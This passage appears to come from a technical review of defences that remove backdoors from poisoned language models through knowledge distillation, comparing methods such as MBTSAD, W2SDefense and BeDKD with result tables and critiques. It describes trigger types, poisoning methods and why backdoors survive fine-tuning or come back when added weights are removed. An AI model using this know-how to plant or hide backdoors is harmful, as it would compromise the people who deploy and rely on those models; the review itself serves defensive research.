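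The hidden-state loss L_hid is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and student's hidden states, summed over the embedding layer and every transformer layer. In the usual 12-layer BERT this makes 13 terms. The classification loss L_cls is ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels. The total is

L = L_att + α L_cls + β L_hid

where α and β are weights that the defender chooses.

### What splitting and distillation each contribute

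Ding and colleagues tested MBTSAD on BERT against three attacks that use rare words as triggers. BadNets is ordinary data poisoning. Layer-wise weight poisoning (LWP) plants the backdoor in the lower layers, and embedding poisoning (EP) changes only the trigger word's embedding. The table gives the ASR in percent at each stage and the student's clean accuracy before and after repair.

| Data and attack | Poisoned model | Fine-tuned on undamaged text | Teacher, retrained on split text | MBTSAD student | Clean accuracy |
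|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNets | 89.88 | 65.02 | 33.38 | 9.65 | 91.32 → 90.17 |
| SST-2, LWP | 94.41 | 93.43 | 25.98 | 15.90 | 90.66 → 90.72 |
| SST-2, EP | 95.17 | 93.78 | 38.38 | 12.83 | 91.21 → 89.07 |
| IMDb, BadNets | 89.94 | 85.77 | 38.46 | 17.24 | 93.48 → 92.92 |
| IMDb, LWP | 95.50 | 95.47 | 30.80 | 16.26 | 92.87 → 93.01 |
| IMDb, EP | 98.66 | 84.03 | 40.15 | 9.64 | 94.03 → 93.65 |

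Token splitting accounted for most of the reduction in ASR. Averaged over the six cases, it reduced the ASR from 93.9% to 34.5%, and distillation then reduced it to 13.6%. Fine-tuning on the same texts without splitting left the ASR at 86.3%, so the quantity of clean data doesn't explain the reduction.

Some of these results are close to what a clean classifier would score. A clean classifier with 90.17% accuracy that made equally many mistakes on positive and negative reviews would have an ASR of about 10%, as the student does after the BadNets attack on SST-2. For IMDb, the corresponding figure is about 7%, but the student's ASR after the same attack is 17.24%.

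Embedding poisoning is particularly hard to remove with a defence that never uses the trigger. The attack poisons only the trigger's embedding, which gets no gradient from text without the trigger. Unless the trigger happened to appear in the split text, the student kept the poisoned embedding, and the fall to 12.83% on SST-2 came from other layers that stopped responding to it.

In all six cases the student also ended with a lower ASR than its teacher, which the subliminal-learning theorem doesn't explain. Extra training could be the cause, because the student trains on the labels and the damaged text as well as on the teacher's internals. Giving the teacher the same extra training without distillation would have tested this, as would distilling from an unrepaired copy of the poisoned model.

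### Removing one loss at a time

Ding and colleagues repeated the distillation step without some of the losses. These are the resulting ASRs, in percent:

| Data and attack | All three losses | Without attention loss | Without hidden-state loss | Classification loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNets | 9.65 | 17.43 | 32.68 | 53.83 |
| SST-2, LWP | 15.90 | 16.67 | 25.11 | 47.26 |
| SST-2, EP | 12.83 | 36.84 | 45.72 | 50.33 |
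| IMDb, BadNets | 17.24 | 15.66 | 25.86 | 36.15 |
| IMDb, LWP | 16.26 | 37.69 | 12.15 | 63.75 |
| IMDb, EP | 9.64 | 20.30 | 39.06 | 18.97 |
| Average | 13.6 | 24.1 | 30.1 | 45.0 |

Despite the method's name, the hidden-state loss contributed more than the attention loss on average. Ding and colleagues added it to protect clean accuracy, but leaving it out more than doubled the average ASR. The ASR fell without it only for LWP on IMDb, where clean accuracy also dropped to 87.13%.

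The effect of leaving out the attention loss varied by setting. It raised the ASR by 24 points for EP on SST-2 and by 21 points for LWP on IMDb, but by only 0.77 points, or about seven test sentences, for LWP on SST-2. For BadNets on IMDb, the ASR fell slightly. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The importance of hidden states fits evidence about where backdoors reside. Ding and colleagues motivate the attention loss by arguing that attention learns to connect triggers with target labels. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) examined toy models with 338,000 parameters and found the connection mostly in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the small networks in each transformer layer that process each token separately after attention has gathered information from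 the others. Replacing any MLP's output with its average removed the backdoor, while the attention heads did not push towards the attacker's output. Models whose MLPs were frozen during poisoning could still learn a backdoor, but it was weaker and took 50% longer. Hidden states include the MLPs' output, whereas attention tables reflect it only indirectly, in later layers. BERT is several hundred times larger than these toy models, so it may not work in the same way.

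The run with only the classification loss is ordinary retraining on split text, although Ding and colleagues describe it as distillation. Its loss compares the student's answers with the true labels and doesn't involve the teacher. The teacher itself was trained this way, with different training settings. The run's average ASR was 45.0%, higher than the teacher's 34.5%. This shows that retraining the student on the labels with the settings of the distillation step isn't enough, so the losses that use the teacher matter.

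It doesn't show whether logit distillation would work, because no run trained the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. It also doesn't show that the teacher has to be cleaner than the student. Matching the hidden states of any competent model might preserve the student's ordinary behaviour while the damaged text and large training steps disrupt the backdoor.

### Settings and data that favour MBTSAD

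The learning rate was 0.00002 for retraining and 0.0005 for distillation, 25 times as high. A high learning rate can itself erase part of what a model has learned. The classification-only run makes it unlikely that the higher rate alone explains the result. However, the algorithm as printed is plain gradient descent, so α also scales the student's steps on the labels, and we can't tell how large those steps were without the value of α. Running all three losses at the lower rate would separate the effect of the teacher from that of the learning rate.

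Ding and colleagues also set the weights α and β separately for each attack, but don't report the values or how they chose them. A defender doesn't know which attack was used on the model, and can't measure the ASR without the trigger. If the weights were chosen using the measured ASR, the results are better than a defender could expect. The choice of weights also affects the comparison between losses, because the reduced versions kept the weights chosen for the full method.

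Assuming that a defender has 20% of the clean training data is generous, because with 5,000 labelled reviews they could fine-tune a fresh public copy of BERT and discard the suspicious model. Ding and colleagues don't compare the repaired student with a fresh model trained on the same 20%. They intend MBTSAD for models with altered architectures, but their experiments use ordinary BERT.

Ding and colleagues tested only word triggers, not ones based on grammar or style, and leave sentence triggers to future work. This gap matters more for MBTSAD than for most defences, because token splitting damages individual words but largely preserves the sentence's word order and structure.

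### The adversarial-training explanation

Ding and colleagues explain token splitting as a simple form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from the inputs it finds hardest. Full adversarial training would choose the alteration that most increases the poisoned model's loss for each sentence separately, but five kinds of alteration and 1,384 sentences give 5¹³⁸⁴ combinations. They instead choose the one alteration that most increases the loss over the whole data set, and retrain the model on the altered sentences. If they are right, the alteration with the highest loss should also remove the backdoor best.

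Besides token splitting, they tried four alterations on SST-2. EDA swaps, deletes, inserts and replaces words, AEDA inserts punctuation, and CWEA replaces words with others that a language model considers likely. The last alteration inserts "cb", a meaningless token that isn't one of the triggers. These are the ASRs in percent after retraining, before any distillation:

| Alteration | BadNets | LWP | EP |
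|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 89.88 | 94.41 | 95.17 |
| Token splitting | 33.38 | 25.98 | 38.38 |
| EDA | 27.19 | 87.28 | 93.86 |
| AEDA | 42.54 | 81.36 | 81.36 |
| CWEA | 94.85 | 88.82 | 69.30 |
| Inserting "cb" | 39.80 | 93.75 | 93.53 |

Ding and colleagues write that token splitting defends best against all three attacks, but EDA did better against BadNets. Token splitting did much better than every other method against LWP and EP.

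Ding and colleagues report loss measurements only for the LWP model. Token splitting gave the highest loss there, 0.5333 on average, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 59% for the correct label. This agrees with the explanation, but it is only one result. For BadNets, the explanation requires EDA to have the highest loss, which wasn't reported. They also plotted the model's internal representations of the texts and found that split texts lay apart from the clean ones, while the other altered texts overlapped with them. Unusual training data may well encourage more general features, but this doesn't explain why the model should forget the trigger in particular.

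A simpler explanation is that split words look like triggers. Token splitting fills the training text with short, meaningless fragments such as "st" and "fu", all in correctly labeled reviews, so the model learns that stray fragments don't predict the label. Occasionally a fragment may be a real trigger. The list of rare words in Kurita and colleagues' attack includes "mn" and "mb", and token splitting can turn "damn" into "da mn" and "dumb" into "du mb", though no common English word would yield "cf" this way. The student would then train on triggered inputs with correct labels, which directly weakens a backdoor.

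The results for "cb" partly support this explanation. Inserting this one fixed fragment worked moderately well against BadNets but hardly at all against LWP and EP, so the model may too easily treat a single fragment as a special case. If token splitting works because the fragments resemble triggers, it should work much less well when the trigger is a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style.

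### Later defences that match internal states

Two papers from August 2026 tested NAD on newer kinds of model. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) applied it to a poisoned vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The paper used NAD only on the image-processing part because the method's original attention maps suit image networks. The ASR fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on clean questions fell by more than three points.

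NAD did better in a test by Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*. They poisoned models that write hardware designs so that the designs contained hidden malicious circuits. On a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, with a clean teacher of the same size, an adapted NAD reduced the ASR from 91% to 24%. RTLGuard, their own method, combines the true answers with logit distillation and alignment of the final hidden states. They added these losses one at a time:

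| Training losses | ASR | Designs that pass functional tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 91% | 19.23% |
| True answers | 30% | 31.41% |
| True answers and logit distillation | 19% | 39.74% |
| True answers, logit distillation and hidden states | 16% | 45.51% |

Most of the reduction came from ordinary training on clean designs, whereas clean training had barely weakened the backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' classifiers. This may be partly because this attack was much less selective. Four fifths of the poisoning examples were malicious, and the poisoning cut the share of working designs from 32.05% to 19.23%, so clean training had a lot of general damage to correct. It is also uncertain whether aligning hidden states improved security, since the fall from 19% to 16% on a test set of 100 prompts amounts to three designs. Aligning them had a clearer effect on the quality of the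 designs.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the problem of clean text by using triggered inputs. They noticed that a trigger makes the attention heads of a poisoned model behave alike. In a version of Llama 2 with the subordinate-clause trigger, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.885 on clean inputs and 0.972 on triggered ones. The defence measures the similarity between heads on incoming inputs and, when it is unusually high, uses the same input to repair the model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

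The method gives each head a safety score:

S = 1 − [0.7 × (highest similarity to any other head) + 0.3 × (relative influence on the loss)]

The method treats heads that score below 0.3 as suspicious and heads that score above 0.7 as safe. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and a relative influence of 0.5 scores 0.16, while one with a similarity of 0.3 and a relative influence of 0.2 scores 0.73. The method then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention table of the safe heads, which acts as the teacher. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model on a few clean samples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones.

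Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on BERT, including the subordinate-clause trigger, on both film reviews and news. These are the averages over the ten combinations:

| Treatment | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 90.0% |
| Alignment only | 19.8% | 82.5% |
| Both | 16.0% | 89.4% |

The ASR before treatment was 94.9%. Alignment therefore removed most of the backdoor, and fine-tuning mainly restored the accuracy lost during alignment. With the subordinate-clause trigger on film reviews, the full method reduced the ASR from 94.16% to 15.66%. It also worked on larger models that generate text, leaving ASRs between 8.5% and 25.7%.

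It is less clear why alignment works. The detector flags heads that have become too similar, yet the loss pulls every flagged head towards the same average table, which makes them more similar still. Alignment may help simply by drawing attention away from the trigger. Accuracy falls when alignment is used alone, which suggests that the heads also lose useful distinctions. The defence also can't begin until an attacker uses the backdoor, and it depends on the trigger making the heads similar enough to detect.

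## Experiments in which a small clean model retrains a large poisoned one

A clean teacher is easier to find if it can be small. In W2SDefense (weak-to-strong defence), Zhao and colleagues use a clean BERT to retrain poisoned models more than 60 times its size. In 16 of their 18 main tests with a word or sentence trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 80% to below 11%. Backdoors with grammatical triggers were harder to remove.

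### The teacher, the student and the three losses

The defender starts with the poisoned model and a clean labelled training set for the task. The first stage trains the teacher. BERT has only 110 million parameters, so the defender can afford to fine-tune all of them. The defender also adds a linear layer to BERT, because the two models' hidden states differ in length. BERT's final hidden state has 768 numbers and that of Llama 3 8B has 4,096. The added layer converts the shorter vector h into one of the right length:

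h_t = Wh + b

For this pair, W is a 4,096 by 768 matrix with about 3.1 million entries, and b is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Both are learned along with the rest of the teacher.

The second stage uses LoRA to train the student on the same clean data. The student minimises

L = α L_ce + β L_KL + γ L_align

L_ce is the cross-entropy between the student's answer and the true label, and it protects clean accuracy. L_KL is the usual logit-distillation loss. The alignment loss is the squared distance between their final hidden states, averaged over the training texts:

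L_align = mean ‖h_s − h_t‖²

The weights α, β and γ matter because the losses have very different scales. If the two hidden states differ by 0.1 in each of 4,096 numbers, their squared distance is about 41. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the student gives each 0.5, the KL loss at temperature 1 is only 0.49. With equal weights, the alignment loss would dominate the training.

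Distillation normally uses a teacher more capable than its student. Zhao and colleagues can use a weaker teacher because the student also learns the task from the true labels. They use the teacher to provide features without a backdoor.

### Results by dataset and trigger

Zhao and colleagues repaired three models: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from an earlier Llama. The tasks were to classify SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), CR (customer reviews) and AG's News (news articles on four topics). The word trigger was "mn", the sentence trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and the syntactic trigger was the subordinate-clause template. For the two review tasks, they planted the backdoor using a different set of reviews from the one the defender later used, since an attacker may not know the victim's data.

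The table compares W2SDefense with ordinary LoRA training on the same clean data. The ASRs are averages over the three models, in percent.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary LoRA | W2SDefense | Lowest and highest with W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 97.5 | 5.2 | 2.20 and 7.04 |
| SST-2, sentence | 91.1 | 10.2 | 9.79 and 10.89 |
| SST-2, syntax | 19.8 | 15.7 | 14.41 and 17.05 |
| CR, word | 95.4 | 5.8 | 2.91 and 8.32 |
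| CR, sentence | 94.0 | 11.2 | 4.99 and 17.88 |
| CR, syntax | 20.3 | 13.5 | 8.96 and 15.83 |
| AG's News, word | 93.4 | 7.7 | 6.80 and 9.33 |
| AG's News, sentence | 93.9 | 16.6 | 8.40 and 32.80 |
| AG's News, syntax | 89.2 | 33.6 | 16.40 and 46.80 |

W2SDefense was most effective against the word trigger. On SST-2, the repaired models labelled about 96% of clean reviews correctly, so even without a backdoor they would have an ASR of roughly 4%. Their measured ASR averaged 5.2%, so the trigger had little remaining effect. Compared with ordinary LoRA training, W2SDefense reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.2 points on SST-2, 0.5 on CR and 1.0 on AG's News, and by less than three points in every test.

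The syntactic results on SST-2 and CR are little evidence of how well the defence works, because ordinary LoRA training already left an ASR of only about 20%, and some of that may come from paraphrases that blur the sentiment of a review. The syntactic backdoor survived ordinary training only on AG's News, so that dataset is the only demanding test of the defence against this trigger. W2SDefense left ASRs on AG's News of 37.60% for Llama 3, 46.80% for Vicuna and 16.40% for Qwen2.5.

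Zhao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna did poorly because backdoors are harder to unlearn in tasks with more than two classes. That can't be the whole explanation, since the word trigger fell to 9.33% on the same model and the same four-way task, so the trigger itself must also matter. A grammatical structure spreads over the whole sentence, and the model also needs grammar to understand ordinary text, so the backdoor may be harder to separate from useful processing.

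W2SDefense was also weak against ProAttack on Qwen2.5. ProAttack uses the prompt itself as the trigger, so it doesn't need an odd word or an inserted sentence. Together with the syntactic results, this suggests that W2SDefense is less reliable when the trigger looks like a normal part of the input.

Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they call them optimal in all settings among defences that preserve accuracy. For the word trigger on Llama 3 and AG's News, pruning matched W2SDefense's ASR of 7.07% and had a higher clean accuracy (92.20% against 90.70%). In another comparison using Qwen2.5, PSIM (a filter that tries to recognise poisoned inputs) achieved an ASR of 0.66%. W2SDefense was still usually the best of the methods they tested, often by a wide margin.

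### Other teachers, model sizes and tasks

The method also works with GPT-2 as the teacher instead of BERT. The ASR for the word trigger on SST-2 was then 0% on Llama 3, 4.40% on Vicuna and 4.62% on Qwen2.5, slightly lower than with BERT. The 0% is a little odd, because the repaired Llama 3 still mislabelled 3.9% of clean reviews. Perhaps all of its mistakes were on reviews that already had the attacker's target label. Or the trigger may have begun to make that label less likely, which would be a new fault that ASR doesn't measure.

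Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After W2SDefense, the ASR was 4.51% at 1.5 billion, 6.38% at 3 billion and 3.41% at 14 billion, while ordinary LoRA training left it above 94% in all three. The figures for the 7-billion model appear to be a copying error, because both accuracies and both ASRs are identical to those given elsewhere for Llama 3 8B. The main results give an ASR of 7.04% for Qwen2.5 7B, so repair worked about equally well at every size. A 14-billion-parameter model is still small compared with the largest current ones.

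W2SDefense still worked on longer texts and against a better-informed attacker. On full IMDb reviews, it lowered the ASR for the word trigger from 90–97% to 2.46–8.33%. When the attacker poisoned the models with SST-2, the same dataset the defender later used, ASRs were 67.55–100% after ordinary LoRA training and 3.74–7.15% after W2SDefense.

Two tests replaced LoRA with p-tuning and prompt-tuning, which train a small set of artificial input vectors and leave the model's pretrained weights unchanged. Ordinary training with either method left attack success rates of at least 96%. With the W2SDefense losses, p-tuning reduced them to 0.11% on Llama 3, 6.27% on Vicuna and 7.37% on Qwen2.5, and prompt-tuning reduced them to 20.35%, 11.77% and 8.91% respectively.

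These repaired models therefore still contain all the poisoned weights, and discarding the trained vectors restores the original backdoor. With LoRA, detaching the added matrices does the same. Zhao and colleagues call the process unlearning, but with these training methods it is closer to suppression. This may be enough for a defender who controls how the model is used, but it is riskier for one who gives the model to others, who may train it further or remove the additions.

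Most of the evidence is about classification, with one experiment each on summarisation and mathematics, both using Qwen2.5. In the summarisation experiment, which used rare characters as the trigger, W2SDefense reduced the ASR on the CRRsum dataset from 95.62% to 0.19%. Summary quality changed only modestly. The ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 58.43 to 59.10 for single words and fell from 48.41 to 46.67 for word pairs. On the mathematical problems, the ASR fell from 90.14% to 3.10% and accuracy from 47.19% to 46.24%.

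These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method can repair a general assistant. An attacker could make an assistant insult people, leak information or write insecure code, and the defender would have to choose training data without knowing which of these to expect.

### Which loss removes the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues' full results for the separate losses, tested with the sentence trigger on SST-2, also show the drop in accuracy. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in percent.

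| Losses | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 99.89 / 95.72 | 90.21 / 96.21 | 83.06 / 96.38 |
| Cross-entropy and KL | 84.27 / 96.32 | 91.20 / 96.16 | 68.54 / 95.94 |
| Cross-entropy and alignment | 5.39 / 94.40 | 5.83 / 95.55 | 32.56 / 94.12 |
| All three | 9.13 / 95.17 | 10.89 / 96.27 | 10.89 / 94.07 |

Adding alignment to cross-entropy reduced the average ASR from 91.1% to 14.6%, while adding the KL loss reduced it only to 81.3%. On Vicuna, the KL loss slightly raised the ASR.

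Alignment also lowered the average clean accuracy by 1.4 points, whereas the KL loss left it almost unchanged, so alignment seems to alter the student more deeply.

According to an appendix to the paper, the KL loss makes the defence more stable, and the table partly supports this. Across the three models, the ASR ranged from 5.39% to 32.56% without the KL loss and from 9.13% to 10.89% with it. However, the KL loss raised the ASR by 3.7 points on Llama 3 and 5.1 on Vicuna, so the evidence for stability depends on Qwen2.5, where the ASR fell by 21.7 points.

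That drop may be too large to be due to chance. The main results include the full method under the same conditions, with ASRs less than one point from those in this table. If the two sets of results came from separate runs, the full method is fairly repeatable. Training without the KL loss could still vary more between runs, and repeating the Qwen2.5 experiment several times would show whether 32.56% is typical.

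The weights on the losses complicate the comparison between alignment and KL. The squared distance between hidden states can be much larger than a KL divergence, so alignment may have had a far stronger influence on training. A larger β might make the KL loss more effective.

One possible reason that alignment on clean text weakens a backdoor is that it replaces the features the student uses to produce its answer. After BERT has learned to classify reviews, its hidden states probably form two clusters, one for each label. The alignment loss moves the student's hidden states to the same two clusters. The poisoning had taught the student to shift its old hidden states towards the target label when the trigger appeared, but the same shift may have little effect on the new ones.

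If replacing the features is enough, the teacher may not have to be clean. A poisoned BERT might work equally well, provided the training text contained no triggers, and so might an arbitrary target vector for each label. If either worked, W2SDefense would need much weaker assumptions. If both failed, that would be good evidence that the clean teacher passes on something more specific.

Alignment mattered less in RTLGuard, which combines the same three kinds of loss but got most of its effect from ordinary training on correct answers. How much alignment helps probably depends on the attack and the task.

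### A re-test on poisoned BERT models

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, tested W2SDefense as a rival to their own method, which uses the poisoned model as the teacher. Their students were poisoned BERT classifiers, and the tasks were SST-2, AG's News and OLID, a collection of posts labelled as offensive or not. They used six attacks, including some with subtler triggers than Zhao and colleagues had tried. These are the ASRs in percent after W2SDefense:

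| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 21.17 | 10.83 | 1.67 |
| Fixed sentence | 55.63 | 6.25 | 0.00 |
| Subordinate clause | 40.09 | 10.00 | 0.39 |
| Poetic style | 27.48 | 47.10 | 10.37 |
| Continuation written by GPT-2 | 4.96 | 10.65 | 2.42 |
| Rewording by GPT-3.5 | 14.19 | 20.81 | 5.21 |
| Average | 27.25 | 17.61 | 3.34 |
| Average before any defence | 95.95 | 97.81 | 99.19 |

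The results on SST-2 are much worse than in the original tests. With the fixed-sentence trigger, the ASR was still 55.63% after retraining, compared with about 10% on the larger models. AG's News was the hardest dataset in the original tests but the easiest here, even with the subordinate-clause trigger.

The choice of clean data probably explains much of this. According to an appendix, Wu and colleagues trained the teacher and repaired the SST-2 models with 100,000 reviews from IMDb. For OLID, they used 24,783 texts from a separate hate-speech dataset. The clean data came from the task itself only for AG's News, where 8,000 articles were enough to reduce the average ASR to 3.34%.

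Zhao and colleagues designed W2SDefense for a defender who has clean training data for the target task. In their SST-2 experiments, the attacker used IMDb to plant the backdoor, and the defender had SST-2. Wu and colleagues gave the defender IMDb instead. Full IMDb reviews are much longer than the single sentences in SST-2, so the hidden states the student learned to match came from rather different text. Wu and colleagues' SST-2 and OLID results are therefore useful evidence about a defender with only related data, but they aren't a replication of the original experiment.

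Other differences might also matter. The student was now a BERT, so it was no larger than its teacher. If the two started from the same pretrained weights, their hidden states would have been easier to match, which could have helped on AG's News. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the clean data while keeping the task fixed, so we can't tell exactly how much harm the mismatch did.

The re-test does support using a teacher. For ordinary fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues assumed that 20% of the data was available and clean. Fine-tuning left average ASRs of 66.53% on SST-2, 84.41% on OLID and 60.47% on AG's News. A fifth of the AG's News training set is 24,000 articles, three times as many as W2SDefense used. On each dataset, W2SDefense left a much lower average ASR than fine-tuning did, even with mismatched data.

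Wu and colleagues criticise W2SDefense for needing large amounts of clean data. Their own results suggest that relevance may matter more than quantity, since the smallest clean set gave the lowest attack success rate. Still, 8,000 labelled examples are far more than the 320 per class that their method uses.

### When repairing the large model is worthwhile

The simplest alternative for a defender who meets all the conditions of W2SDefense is to deploy the clean teacher and discard the poisoned model. This would reduce accuracy on SST-2. Wu and colleagues' clean BERT was 91.97% accurate, while Zhao and colleagues' repaired large models averaged 95.8%. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the large models' error rate was about half of BERT's.

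On AG's News, the repaired large models may have no such advantage. They averaged 91.8%, while the clean BERT reached 93.96%. BERT isn't necessarily the inherently better model, because it had 120,000 training articles in this comparison and the large models had 8,000. But a defender with plenty of labelled news articles has little reason to repair a suspicious 8-billion-parameter model just to sort them by topic.

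Fine-tuning a clean large model would avoid the loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA training on SST-2, applied to clean versions of the three large models, gave accuracies of 95.94% for Llama 3, 96.49% for Vicuna and 96.27% for Qwen2.5. The models repaired after the word-trigger attack were about as accurate, at 95.83%, 96.37% and 96.32%, but they retained some risk of a hidden backdoor. Anyone who can download BERT from an official source can usually download an openly released large model the same way.

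Zhao and colleagues answer that some victims lack the computing power and training samples for full fine-tuning, so they outsource the whole job. This explains how a victim might end up with a poisoned model, but it is a less convincing reason to repair that model. W2SDefense requires a clean training set and a LoRA run on the large model, and a victim who can supply both could instead start again from the official weights.

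Repair makes more sense when the suspicious model has a valuable ability that the official one lacks, perhaps because a third party trained it at great expense on private data. The main experiments don't test this case, because they measure accuracy only on the task used for the repair. A student whose final hidden states are trained to match those of a BERT sentiment classifier probably wouldn't keep its other abilities. A useful experiment would poison a model that has several specialised skills, repair it with data for one of them and measure its performance on the rest.

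Fully fine-tuning the poisoned model is another option, and it needs no teacher. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, it left an attack success rate of 7.37% on Llama 3, close to what W2SDefense usually achieved, but 17.38% on Vicuna and 80.74% on Qwen2.5. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which of these outcomes had occurred.

Later results support this caution about fine-tuning. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning left ASRs of 99.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and 99.8% on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The paper attributes the Qwen2.5 result to the attacker's use of LoRA to plant the backdoors, arguing that this put them in directions of the weight space that fine-tuning hardly changes. CleanGen, a defence that uses a second model as a reference, did much better, with ASRs of 3.7% and 12.3%. A clean reference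 therefore seems useful even when the defender doesn't use it for distillation.

The teacher must also be clean, because Zhao and colleagues found in *Breaking PEFT Limitations* that feature alignment can pass a backdoor from a poisoned small teacher to a large student. It is reasonable to trust the official copies of BERT and GPT-2, because many people have examined these old models, and a determined defender could train a model as small as BERT from scratch. Tasks that BERT can't do require a newer, more capable teacher, which is harder to assume is clean.

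*SpecGuard* (2026) makes a similar assumption but uses the small clean model to detect triggers while the large model is running. It relies on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. A trigger changes the large model's behaviour, so the share of drafted tokens it accepts should be unusual. The defender needs only a little ordinary traffic to learn the normal acceptance rate, with no labelled data or further training. Detection doesn't remove the backdoor, so the defender has to keep monitoring.

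Other recent methods do not use a clean teacher. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* also combines cross-entropy, KL and hidden-state losses, but it compares clean and triggered versions of the same text within a single model, so the defender must know or reconstruct the trigger. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues, including W2SDefense's lead author Shuai Zhao, list the need for additional clean models among the limitations of existing defences. They train a copy of the poisoned model to diverge from the original on inputs that a detector has flagged. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of the poisoned model as the teacher, for models that generate text by filling in masked positions. Once the defender has identified the trigger, this method needs neither labels nor a clean reference model.

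## Experiments in which the poisoned model is its own teacher

A poisoned model answers ordinary inputs correctly, so a defender who has no clean model can still use it as a teacher. However, a student that imitates it only on ordinary inputs keeps the backdoor. Three recent methods therefore add triggered inputs to the training. BeDKD and DUP train the student to diverge from the teacher's answers to those inputs, while UNMASK trains it to answer them as the teacher does when the trigger is removed. In their main tests, all three reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to below 4%, but each first has to find either the trigger or examples that contain it.

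### Why a copy keeps the backdoor

Wu and colleagues tested plain distillation as a comparison for BeDKD, with a poisoned BERT teaching a copy of itself on clean film reviews from SST-2. Across six triggers, the average attack success rate fell only from 95.95% to 92.91%. Only the poetic-style trigger's rate fell by more than two points, from 85.14% to 69.60%.

The student's starting point helps explain this. At first its outputs and hidden states are identical to the teacher's, so the imitation loss and its gradient are zero. Only the true labels can change the student, and they have little effect because it already labels most clean reviews correctly. Once they change it, the imitation loss pulls it back towards the poisoned model. The training set also has no triggered reviews to correct the backdoor.

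Fine-tuning without a teacher left a lower attack success rate (ASR), 66.53%, so imitating the teacher may have helped preserve the backdoor. However, the distillation may also have used less data.

Earlier methods avoided the problem by making the two copies different before distillation. Ding and colleagues retrained the teacher on damaged text, and Pang and colleagues randomised some of the student's weights.

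### How BeDKD finds poisoned samples

BeDKD is for a defender who has trained a model on a downloaded data set that an attacker had poisoned. The defender has the poisoned samples but doesn't know which ones they are. Someone who downloaded only the finished weights couldn't use the method in this form. The defender also needs a small set of labelled samples known to be clean. The main tests used 320 per class.

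The search uses another copy of the poisoned model. The defender gives the clean samples wrong labels and trains the copy to minimise

L_copy = 0.3 L_flip + 0.7 L_imitate

L_flip is the cross-entropy on the wrong labels. L_imitate measures how far the copy differs from the poisoned model in its output probabilities at temperature 1.5 and in its final hidden states. Training on the wrong labels damages the copy's judgement of ordinary text. The training text contains no triggers, so the copy should still give the attacker's label to triggered text. The defender benefits here from the backdoor's persistence, which makes plain distillation fail.

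The defender then runs both models on the whole training set and computes a score for each sample:

D(x) = (1/K) Σ_y |f(x, y) − c(x, y)|

K is the number of labels, and f(x, y) and c(x, y) are the probabilities that the poisoned model and the copy give to label y. If D is below 0.1, the method treats the sample as poisoned.

Suppose the poisoned model gives an ordinary positive review a 0.05 probability of being negative. At temperature 1, and ignoring the hidden states, the copy minimizes the combined loss by giving the review a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. The copy still labels the review correctly, but D is 0.285, so the method treats the review as clean. If the two models give a triggered review 0.99 and 0.97 probabilities of being negative, D is 0.02 and the method flags it.

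On SST-2, the search missed an average of 21% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones. Without L_imitate, it missed 62% and wrongly flagged 14%. Training the copy only on wrong labels evidently disrupted the backdoor as well as its ability to classify clean samples.

BeDKD needs only 32 poisoned samples, so misses matter less than they might seem to. False alarms are more serious when poisoning is rare. For the poetic-style trigger, the search missed 50.23% of poisoned samples and flagged 1.49% of clean ones. If an attacker poisoned 5% of a training set, the search would flag about 25 poisoned and 14 clean samples per thousand. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it would flag about five poisoned and 15 clean ones, so most of the flagged samples would be clean. The algorithm as printed takes the first 32 samples below the threshold, but taking the 32 with the lowest scores might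 give a purer set.

### Imitation and repulsion in BeDKD

The poisoned model, now frozen, becomes the teacher, and a fresh copy of it becomes the student. Each round of training has two parts. On the clean samples, the student minimises

L_trust = 0.3 L_label + 0.7 L_imitate

L_label is the cross-entropy on the true labels, and L_imitate has the same form as before, with a temperature of 2.5. On the 32 flagged samples, the student minimises

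L_punish = −(0.3 L_label + 0.7 L_imitate)

Here the label comes from the poisoned training set and is usually the attacker's target. The minus sign moves the student away from both that label and the teacher's response. Training alternates between the two losses for 50 rounds.

The table shows how often the search missed poisoned samples on SST-2, followed by the ASR after three treatments, all in percent.

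| Trigger | Poisoned samples missed | Plain distillation | Plain distillation plus the search | BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.00 | 100.00 | 20.50 | 0.00 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.00 | 100.00 | 14.41 | 0.00 |
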